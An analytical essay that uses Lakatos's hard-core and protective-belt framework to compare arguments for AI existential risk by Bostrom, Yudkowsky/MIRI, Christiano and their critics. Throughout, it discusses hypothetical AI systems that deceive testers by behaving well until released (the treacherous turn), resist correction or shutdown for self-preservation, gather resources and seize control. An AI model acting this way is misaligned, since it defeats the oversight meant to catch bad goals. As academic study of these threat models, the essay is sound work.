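# Rival core commitments among proponents of AI existential risk

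## The question, and how to tell what a theory will not give up

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of what it otherwise could. People who argue that this risk is serious agree on that conclusion far more than on the reasons for it. Well-known versions of the case come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. A looser group of writers expects competition among companies and states to cause the catastrophe, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

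Christiano and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, accept the same premise but draw very different conclusions from it. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that engineers must get a dangerous AI system right on the "first critical try", because a failure the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everybody would leave nobody to try again. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts this but accuses Yudkowsky of sliding to the much stronger claim that researchers can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that try. Yudkowsky does allow that researchers can learn from weaker systems, but he expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems that are already lethal, and he concludes that humanity is on course to fail. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error. He worries that nothing forces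 a company to solve the problem before it builds the dangerous system, which makes the institutional problem much harder but the scientific one only a little harder.

A list of shared beliefs would hide this difference, because both men would include the claim about the first critical try. Which claims could proponents of AI existential risk give up and still expect catastrophe? Without those claims, would they still share a theory?

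### Hard core, protective belt and heuristic

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) devised a vocabulary for such questions in a 1970 essay, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He wanted to explain why good scientists so often keep a theory after an observation has gone against it. He argued that philosophers should judge a connected series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. The theories in a programme share a *hard core* of claims that its researchers have decided to hold fixed. A *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and researchers revise these assumptions when a prediction fails. They also have a *positive heuristic*, a partly worked-out set of hints about which problems to take up next and how to improve the belt.

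Lakatos's classic example was Newtonian physics. Its core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out, an astronomer cannot predict what will appear in the night sky from these laws alone. The astronomer must also make assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved, any of which may be wrong.

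By the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, though they could have blamed the law of gravitation instead. They used the deviations to calculate where the planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, searched where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted spot. The discovery added a planet to the belt and left the core untouched, turning an apparent refutation into one of the programme's great successes.

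Le Verrier then tried the same approach with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes nearest the Sun moves around its orbit slightly faster than Newtonian calculations predict, and in 1859 he proposed that unseen matter inside the orbit was responsible. Astronomers searched there for a planet, which they named Vulcan, and never found it, but they kept Newton's laws. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the motion in 1915 without any extra body. Lakatos counts eighty-five years between astronomers' accepting the anomaly and their accepting it as a falsification, though Einstein's paper came fifty-six years after Le Verrier's announcement. In Lakatos's view, astronomers were not unreasonable to wait so long.

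The two episodes have the same logical form. Let H stand for the hard core, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

(H and A) implies O.

If O does not occur, at least one of H and A is false, but logic does not determine which. Newtonians revised A because they had decided to protect H, which is why Lakatos described the core as irrefutable "by the methodological decision of its protagonists".

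Lakatos thought some such decisions were better than others. He imagined a physicist who explains a planet's unexpected orbit by an unseen planet nearby, the failure to find that planet by a cloud of cosmic dust, and a satellite's failure to detect the cloud by a magnetic field that disturbed its instruments. Each explanation could lead to a discovery or be published and forgotten. Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and *degenerating* otherwise. When a programme stops predicting new facts, its members may have to abandon even the core.

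The positive heuristic is easiest to see in the order of Newton's work, as Lakatos reconstructs it. Newton began with one point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His third law of motion ruled that model out, so he let the sun and the planet revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies size, set them spinning, and only after that let the planets attract one another. Difficulties inside the theory prompted most of these changes, and Newton needed few new observations until late in the sequence. He knew that his early models were false and roughly how he would replace them. Someone who plans work this way takes a great deal for granted, so the plan is useful evidence of what they regard as settled.

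### The concepts that the arguments share

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out roughly the standard argument for the danger. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. Whatever goal the system ends up with, it has reason to preserve itself and gather resources. It may also learn to improve its own design, and if each improvement makes the next one easier, its abilities could soon far exceed ours. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. When people notice the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it or switch it off, it resists, and by then it is too capable for them to stop. Few proponents accept every step in this form, but they use the same terms to say where they depart from it.

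*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Writers have very different standards for success. Yudkowsky's is about as low as possible. He would accept a system that completed some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts any survivors at all as success. When he calls alignment too difficult for researchers on their present course, he means they are unlikely to meet even this standard.

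*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, so a brilliant system need not have decent aims. The thesis concerns what is possible and does not predict which goals developers will produce. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, resources, greater cognitive ability and the protection of one's goals from alteration. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. People are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, and they might switch it off, so it has reason to harm them even though it bears them no ill will.

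*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Proponents argue over whether it will be fast or slow, but "slow" can be misleading. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant gives Christiano's definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, several times the present world rate. Another participant recalls taking "fast" to mean something more extreme, in which a single program rewrites itself into superintelligence within days or months, before anything comparable exists. Someone could reject that scenario and still expect the fastest economic change in history.

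*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. It differs from extinction because people could survive a takeover but have no further say in their future. Swoboda and colleagues complain, with some justification, that critics and proponents alike use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they propose reserving "existential risk" for extinction. That would make the terms clearer, but it would leave out part of what proponents fear. Christiano, for example, says his main worry is the deliberate and irreversible disempowerment of humanity, which need not kill everyone.

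### Four ways to find a core

Lakatos studied programmes that ran for decades and left a long record of failed predictions and repairs. The case for AI risk is younger, and much of it consists of essays and forum posts by people who are still changing their minds. Four kinds of evidence can help identify what such a person treats as core, though all four can mislead.

What an author calls essential may not reveal the core of a theory, because such statements can differ even within one essay. Yudkowsky writes that the first critical try is the source of "practically all of the real lethality" in the problem. The newer introduction to the same essay traces the danger to orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the technical difficulty of alignment, and does not include the first try. The two statements are compatible, since the introduction explains why an AI system would be hostile and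 the later remark explains why people could not fix it in time. But a reader who saw only one of them would identify a different core from a reader who saw only the other. Emphasis also depends on the audience. Yudkowsky presents his list as a set of truths chosen to contradict mistakes that various people make, so a point may be prominent because many readers get it wrong. Christiano considers the list mostly rhetoric or pedagogy, and thinks its choice of important ideas owes more to Yudkowsky's personal interests than to the problem.

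A reader can also apply a *removal test* by taking one claim out of an argument and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI system emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and so obtains microscopic factories that it uses to kill everyone. He holds that a sufficiently capable system would find some route to overwhelming power even without nanotechnology, so the example belongs to the belt.

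Yudkowsky more or less runs the test on the first critical try himself. He writes that with unlimited retries, humanity would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, which makes the claim look like part of the core. Yet he also writes that a time limit alone, even with as many safe retries as anyone wanted, would still be a challenge that threatened humanity. Without the first critical try, then, he would lose his near-certainty of disaster but still see a serious danger, so whether the claim is core depends on which of those conclusions the reader has in mind.

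The removal test also fails when an argument has several independent routes to its conclusion. Suppose either of two developments would be enough for catastrophe. A reader who removes each in turn finds that the conclusion still follows both times, and may wrongly infer that neither matters. Christiano notes that hopes about alignment can have this "disjunctive" structure just as fears can. In such cases it makes more sense to remove claims in groups. Even then, the test can only show how an argument is structured, not how attached a person is to its claims, since someone may cling to a claim that the argument does not need.

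The test closest to Lakatos's own method is to watch which claims people keep when events surprise them. Recent AI progress allows such a test, because companies have released one somewhat better model after another, with time to study each. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can therefore improve their safeguards step by step along with the models. The article reports that Yudkowsky and others still fear there is not enough time. The participants in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* argue over the same evidence. The post they discuss objects that the sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky associates with new alignment problems has not arrived, although AI already does much of the work in AI research. One commenter replies that the absence of a jump was no surprise, because the models of the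 time still depended on people to guide them. In Lakatos's terms, the commenter keeps the prediction of a jump and revises an assumption about when to expect it.

Such a reply may be a sound defence or an evasion, and the exchange alone does not show which. Much depends on what the theory originally predicted, which is disputed. The participant who had understood MIRI to expect self-improvement within days or months says that people now describe this as a scenario their model merely did not rule out. Another answers that a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky explicitly left the speed of takeoff open. If that is right, gradual progress was never evidence against the core, and the core's survival shows little about anyone's commitment to it. Christiano similarly complains that many of Yudkowsky's predictions apply only to some later stage of AI development, which makes his track record impossible to assess.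 An observer also cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone keeps a claim because the evidence for it is good or because they have decided never to give it up.

Choices of work and policy are another kind of evidence, since people act on assumptions that they may never write down. A researcher who spends years on methods for supervising AI systems presumably thinks that supervision could work. But such inferences can easily be wrong. Christiano's research concentrates on cases in which almost every factor turns out badly, while much of his hope for survival lies in easier cases that it does not address, so his research agenda alone would make him seem far more pessimistic than he is. He also observes that researchers drift towards tractable problems, in which case their choices reveal more about the available methods than about the danger.

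Policy proposals need similar care. Yudkowsky's standard example of an act drastic enough to stop others from building a lethal AI is to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train their models. He says he does not advocate it. He chose it to indicate roughly how powerful such an act would have to be, because he thinks the public is not ready to discuss the real candidates.

An attribution is stronger when these kinds of evidence agree. It is reasonable to call a claim core if an author calls it essential, the conclusion fails without it, the author has kept defending it despite awkward evidence, and the author's work makes little sense unless it is true. Few cases meet all four conditions. Lakatos's core is also something that the members of a programme share, and he remarks that it forms slowly, through trial and error. Looking for one in a single living author stretches the concept,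 and the right finding may sometimes be that no core has formed yet.

Most proponents of AI existential risk do not describe their views in Lakatos's terms, so any core that a reader ascribes to them is an interpretation. Lakatos interpreted scientists in the same way, and recommended that historians first reconstruct a programme as a rational enterprise and then compare the reconstruction with what happened. His example of William Prout, an English chemist, shows why the comparison matters. Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. In the main text of his essay, Lakatos describes Prout as aware of contrary measurements and ready to blame them on impure samples, as a defender of a hard core should be. In a footnote, he admits that the real Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine's atomic weight as exactly 36.

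## Bostrom's 2014 argument: what could happen, or what will happen

Readers have sometimes remembered Nick Bostrom's argument as firmer than it is in his text. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought the case for AI existential risk to a wide public with *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a critical essay in Quillette (2024), if one accepts Bostrom's premises, "it seems highly likely" that doom is the default outcome. A university's map of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives a weaker conclusion, that an intelligence explosion is "a serious possibility" and that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" if one occurs.

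The map is closer to the text, but the other reading has some basis in Bostrom's wording. Chapter 8 of his book calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", while Chapter 9 opens by supposing that humanity faces it "as the default outcome", without the word "plausible".

### Six premises

Bostrom named and defended two of his premises, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Chapter 8 of the book lists them second and third, after the point that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. The list below adds three more claims that the argument relies on, so it is partly a reconstruction.

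| | Premise | Bostrom's wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can build superintelligence, perhaps this century | "somewhat likely" | Possibility, with a weak forecast of timing |
| 2 | The first superintelligence could overpower everyone else | "might well get a decisive strategic advantage" | Possibility, resting on a conditional about takeoff speed |
| 3 | Orthogonality | "could in principle be combined" | Possibility |
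| 4 | Instrumental convergence | "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents" | Conditional: if an agent has one of many goals, it will probably seek certain means |
| 5 | Humane values are harder to build in than a simple goal | "technically a lot easier" (of the simple goal) | Comparison of difficulty, used to forecast what happens without special effort |
| 6 | Good behaviour in tests does not show that a system is safe | "behaving nicely while in the box is a convergent instrumental goal" | Conditional: if a system is unfriendly and clever enough, it will pass |

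Bostrom uses "will" and "would" confidently only in conditional claims. He writes that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, "our fate would be sealed". He is far less sure that one will exist, and he warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

The second premise depends on how fast a machine could improve. Bostrom writes the rate as

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the *optimization power* (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) and R is its *recalcitrance* (how hard it is to improve). Human engineers supply most of O at first. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. In one of his examples, recalcitrance keeps falling as intelligence rises. A system that used to double its capability every 18 months then takes 7.5 months over the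 first doubling after the crossover, and has improved a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration. He thinks a fast takeoff (hours, days or weeks) or a medium one more likely than a slow one lasting years or decades, which he does not rule out.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, to judge how large leads tend to be. The second country lagged the first by one to sixty months. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff, so if takeoff is fast, one project will almost certainly finish before another begins. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could then form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

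The fifth premise concerns the winner's goals. A superintelligence given the goal of making people happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. It may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. A more modest goal does not obviously help. A system told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it has reason to keep counting and inspecting them and to build more computers to check its own reasoning. Bostrom leaves open whether some of these problems can be solved, but he claims that people find it much easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one.

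His confidence in this premise grew between the two works. In the conclusion of the 2012 paper, he calls a superintelligence that cares only about calculating pi "probably technically easier" to build than one with humane values. In an otherwise almost identical passage of the book, he calls it "in fact technically a lot easier". The comparison made most sense when people imagined programmers writing a goal in code. Developers now shape their systems' behaviour largely with examples and feedback, and it is not obvious that they could train a system to care only about pi more easily than they could train it to be helpful.

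Bostrom uses the *treacherous turn* to argue that tests may not catch a bad goal. He imagines decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but smarter software makes both safer. Engineers conclude, from good data, that smarter systems are safer. They then test a far more capable AI in a closed environment, where it behaves impeccably, and they release it. But an unfriendly system that understood its position would behave as well in the test as a friendly one, because good behaviour would get it released. If both kinds of system pass nearly every time, the engineers learn almost nothing from a pass about which kind they have.

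An AI can make a treacherous turn without having deceived anyone beforehand. If it wants to please its sponsor, it may do so honestly for years by giving good answers and making money, until it becomes intelligent enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

### Why orthogonality gives no probability

In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom limits orthogonality to what is "logically possible" and says it does not imply that any particular combination of goal and intelligence would be easy to build. His colleague Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He too argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals "can exist in our universe".

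The orthogonality thesis is compatible with any probability that a superintelligence will have bad goals. If engineers had a reliable way to give an AI humane goals and used it on every superintelligence, none would have bad goals. If every attempt to instil humane goals failed, all of them would. The thesis would be true in either case, because the same agents would be possible.

Counting possible goals does not show how likely a bad one is either. Perhaps most possible goals leave no room for human welfare, but developers do not pick goals at random, just as engineers do not arrange steel at random. Orthogonality does remove the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become benevolent simply by being intelligent, and the treacherous turn removes another source of comfort. But neither shows how often systems will have bad goals.

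Reaching a probability takes forecasts. Let D mean that the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, B that its goal is one whose pursuit would ruin humanity's future, and H that it carries the goal out. Then, given that someone builds a superintelligence,

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(D) × P(B given D) × P(H given D and B).

In his summary of the argument, Bostrom says that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours and "would likely" have reason to gather resources without limit. He attaches no numbers to these words, and they are consistent with very different estimates. Reading them as 30, 50 and 80 per cent would give a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, while reading them as 80, 80 and 95 per cent would give 61 per cent.

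The word "default" adds a further condition. Bostrom says the first superintelligence may have some random or crude goal "absent a special effort". A prediction would therefore also require forecasting how hard developers will try and whether their efforts will work.

### Critics, and the case for precaution

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, has criticised this gap most strongly. His talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) argued for "measured skepticism". He went much further in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In a forum discussion of the interview, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he writes that he no longer finds the central argument of Bostrom's book "very compelling". The interview was released by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had recommended work on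 AI risk. It reports his complaint that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and the many career changes they had motivated.

Garfinkel objects that even if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, developers won't necessarily make a system highly intelligent before finding out what its goals are. They usually improve a system's abilities and behaviour together, because a capable machine that does the wrong thing is of little use to them. Garfinkel also questions the picture of a "brain in a box", a single powerful system that appears suddenly in a world otherwise like today's. If progress is smooth, people should meet weaker versions of the problem first.

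Bostrom could answer with the treacherous turn. Commercial pressure rewards systems that behave well, and a clever system with a bad goal behaves well too. But this answer works only if the system showed no sign of its bad goal earlier, when it was too weak to hide anything. We can't infer from the orthogonality thesis whether bad goals would be visible that early, because that depends on how AI develops.

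Another omission is that Bostrom's central argument mostly takes for granted an agent with a final goal, although his book also considers AI built as a mere tool. His theses about the goals such agents would have, which the philosopher David Thorstad also disputes, do not apply if the first superintelligence is not an agent of this kind. Grace (2022), a critic, makes the missing step explicit by writing out the argument as a series of likelihoods. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* begins with the claim that any given superhuman system is "likely to be 'goal-directed'", and gives reasons to expect this, for example that such behaviour is economically valuable, before listing the holes she sees in the case.

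The best reply is that Bostrom never needed a high probability. The preface names the view he most wants to defeat, a "null hypothesis" on which people can safely or reasonably ignore superintelligence for the time being. Suppose some precaution costs C and lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δp, and let L be the loss if catastrophe happens. The precaution is worth taking when

Δp × L > C.

With eight billion lives at stake, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation. Garfinkel's position supports the reply, since he rejects the central argument but still ranks AI safety and governance as high priorities.

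But showing that a disaster is possible does not establish a value for Δp, and people sensibly ignore most possible disasters. The reply needs some evidence that the risk is more than minute and that the precaution would reduce it. It also works best when the precaution is cheap, such as a few research grants. If the precaution is to delay a technology that could cure most diseases, C becomes enormous, and the difference between a 2 per cent risk and a 60 per cent risk matters a great deal.

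### Removing the fast takeoff and the single winner

Bostrom's argument depends less on a fast takeoff than one might expect. He describes a medium takeoff in which the leading project starts six months ahead of its rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month twelve, while the rival reaches the crossover only in month fifteen, so the leader wins even though the two takeoffs overlap.

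A slow takeoff weakens Bostrom's argument more. He thinks it "highly likely" that several projects would then advance in parallel, perhaps with none able to dominate the rest. But the gap between projects can widen late in the process, so a slow start does not guarantee a balance of power at the end.

Bostrom accepts that if no system ever becomes dominant, a balance of power might stop any one AI from taking over the world, because its rivals could hold it back with legal and economic sanctions. He compares a misaligned AI in this position to a rich foundation whose mission came from a random word generator: "not a species-level threat, but surely a wasted opportunity". Instrumental convergence is also less certain in this case. He argues that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to gather resources indefinitely, but says that the strategic considerations among competitors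 are not yet well understood.

The route to extinction that Bostrom describes in chapter 8 requires a single winner. That assumption is part of the argument's core, while the fast takeoff is a supporting assumption. Neither is essential to the broader claim that superintelligence is too dangerous to ignore. A separate chapter of the book considers worlds with many powers, and discusses mass unemployment, Malthusian population growth and the chance that a singleton forms later anyway.

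### What Bostrom has written since

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) calls superintelligence a "speculative prospect" that would bring both political challenges and opportunities. Bostrom's next book on the subject, *Deep Utopia* (2024), starts from a successful transition. According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, it explores what an ideal life would be in the world that followed. This change of subject does not necessarily mean that Bostrom changed his mind, since someone can ask what success would be like without predicting it. He had already written in the 2014 preface that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values.

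*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is much better evidence, because in it Bostrom considers how much risk would be worth taking. He compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine.

His simplest model assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everybody at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

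(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the gain in lifespan. If success raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

A second model asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the initial risk, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly rates of death before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

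t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or no delay at all if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the formula recommends waiting a little over nine years. From 20 per cent it recommends about eight months, and from 10 per cent an immediate launch. Bostrom runs his models on initial risks from 1 to 99 per cent and does not say which he believes.

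The mathematician Olle Häggström regards the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's case for speed considers only people already alive. It leaves out future generations, whose loss, on many views, makes extinction so much worse than other disasters. In a post introducing the paper, Bostrom says that he set aside a planned analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that it "might never get done". The argument for speed had already appeared in the 2014 book, in a section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 27*, the reason is that advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

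Bostrom therefore does not clearly lower his estimate of the danger in the 2026 paper. He still writes that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk", including the risk of catastrophic misalignment. He neither defends nor withdraws orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which his calculations do not depend on. He has kept the idea that superintelligence could decide humanity's prospects for good or ill, and that idea is the best candidate for his core commitment.

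He has softened several other premises. He allows in a footnote to the 2026 paper that there may be no single moment of launch but a gradual series of advances and deployments, although he assumes one moment in his models for simplicity. He describes any lead the top developer has as a small number of months, and he considers the possibility that the United States and China arrive at nearly the same time. By his 2014 reasoning, a lead that short would be decisive only if the takeoff were fairly quick. He also writes that it is "far from certain" that everyone would die if somebody deployed a misaligned superintelligence. In the book he had said only that humanity "could easily" become extinct, so he has changed his emphasis more than he has retracted a claim.

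The treacherous turn has fared worst. In 2014 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's capacity for strategic planning defeats safety methods that rely on watching its behaviour. In 2026 he expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to study, and recommends a short pause at that stage to take advantage of it. In some of this work, researchers could intervene on the system's internal workings as well as watch its behaviour. But in his model of testing, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80 per cent of the time. The model therefore leaves out the unfriendly AI of the earlier book, which would pass nearly every test.

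## MIRI: alignment has to work on the first try that matters

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI expect tests of a superintelligence before its release to fail just when they matter most, while Bostrom has recently been optimistic about such testing. Researchers will have to use what they learned from AI systems that could not defeat humanity to align one that could, and MIRI thinks this knowledge will not be enough.

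Yudkowsky made the argument in *AGI Ruin* and developed it with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticise the book, complain that AI safety researchers have no standard argument for outsiders to answer, but they regard the book as the nearest thing to "a canonical case for AI doom".

### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

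Near the start of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denies that alignment is impossible. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of the activation function, a small formula that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes training signals poorly through many layers. It took them that long to discover and adopt ReLU, a much simpler formula that outputs max(x, 0) and works far better. Yudkowsky expects people to build the first dangerous AI with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

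Yudkowsky considers a try critical if the system could win by any means. A system would meet that condition if it could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. It would also meet it if it understood people well enough to manipulate them through any channel that let it send messages and receive answers.

Developers usually train a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model so that it scores better. They can't do this with lethal behaviour, because if a system killed its operators, nobody would be left to score it. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour lasting in dangerous ones. Machine-learning researchers call this change in conditions a *distributional shift*, meaning that the system faces situations unlike those in its training. Rehearsing would also be too expensive.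 Developers wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, Yudkowsky's example of what it would take to stop rival developers.

Yudkowsky also expects new problems to appear as systems become more intelligent. One is deception of the kind in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Without knowing the order in which these problems will arise, he guesses that deception will come about halfway through. About half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would then first appear after systems had become able to deceive, when researchers could no longer trust what they saw. To solve those later problems in advance, using weaker systems, researchers would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in those systems, and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones.

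An AI may not seriously consider overthrowing its developers until it expects to succeed. Researchers could stage such an opportunity for a weaker system and train it not to rebel. Yudkowsky predicts that this training would change the system's thinking only in narrow ways, and that the changes would not last once it became superintelligent.

Yudkowsky thinks a system's abilities carry over to new conditions better than its good behaviour does. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it does not correct a goal that matches the developers' goal only in the situations they tested, because the system scores well in all of those. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced an intelligence that generalised well enough to take people to the Moon. But people did not end up wanting as many descendants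 as possible, and they invented contraception.

That is a single case, and natural selection had no foresight. In a 2021 exchange with Soares, Carlsmith called it weak evidence of how hard alignment would be for developers intelligently trying to avoid such a result.

Succeeding on the first try is also harder when many things have to go right together. If alignment rested on twenty independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of holding in the new conditions, the chance that all twenty would hold is about 36 per cent. With a 99.5 per cent chance for each, it rises to about 90 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and Yudkowsky gives none of his own. He identifies many ways to fail, but his confidence in failure also depends on how reliably each part of a solution would carry over to the new conditions, and he relies heavily on analogy to judge that.

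### Before and After

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the first critical try as a gap between two periods, Before and After. MIRI's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains the gap further. In the Before period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing it. In the After period, one superintelligence or a group of them could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align the AI during the Before period, and the alignment has to last into the After period.

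The staff ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the real job, so Bob has good reason to behave, even if he plans to intimidate parliament as soon as he commands an army. The trial might expose an impulsive tyrant, but a patient one would pass it, like the unfriendly AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

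Researchers might avoid this problem by reading the AI's internal states and predicting what it would do with real power. MIRI's staff answer that the prediction would depend on a theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent, and that nobody could fully test the theory without running the dangerous system. Researchers might instead trick a weaker AI into believing that it could already take over, but they would then be testing only an AI unintelligent enough to be fooled. That AI would also have only been told that an escape route exists, and it might behave differently if it had found one itself and understood it in detail. These objections show that researchers could not be sure their methods had worked, which is weaker than showing that the methods would fail.

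In a footnote, MIRI's staff give a thought experiment in which aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it for failing. Scientists then discover Newtonian mechanics and ask permission to launch. The theory has made thousands of successful predictions and has only a few small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit, which Newtonian astronomers tolerated for decades. But the delivery has to travel at close to the speed of light, where Newton's laws break down, so a launch would doom everyone. The regulator would have to refuse permission because of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. MIRI's staff doubt that a real regulator could do so, which is one reason they want humanity to "back off from the problem entirely".

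MIRI's staff could still agree with Lakatos that astronomers were reasonable to keep Newton's laws. Using a theory in ordinary research requires much less evidence than staking everyone's life on it in untested conditions.

Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the book's comparison between AI alignment and space probes. Tests on Earth can only approximate a landing on Mars, and the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, seems to have crashed because its builders had not perfectly anticipated the conditions. MIRI's staff accept that some missions work the first time, but they credit this to robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they say AI researchers do not have.

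### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk magazine, argues that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff that the book barely defends. She thinks people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly quick, and only one if current systems are so unlike superintelligence that studying them teaches researchers nothing. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, she reports, but she disagrees.

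Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but says the book helped him see that the main argument does not need one. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they could not try again after a miss, because the result would be global, lethal and irreversible.

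Harms is right that people who get only one attempt can still learn a lot beforehand. But deflecting an asteroid is easier than the task MIRI describes. Engineers can practise on a harmless asteroid, as NASA did in 2022, and a dangerous one obeys the same physics. An AI, unlike an asteroid, might behave well during testing in order to cause harm later. To show that a single attempt would probably fail, MIRI must also show that practice on weak AI systems is a poor guide to strong ones.

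In the comments on Harms's post, Collier conceded that it was too strong to say everything in the book rests on an intelligence explosion. She still held the narrower view that its argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous system and earlier ones.

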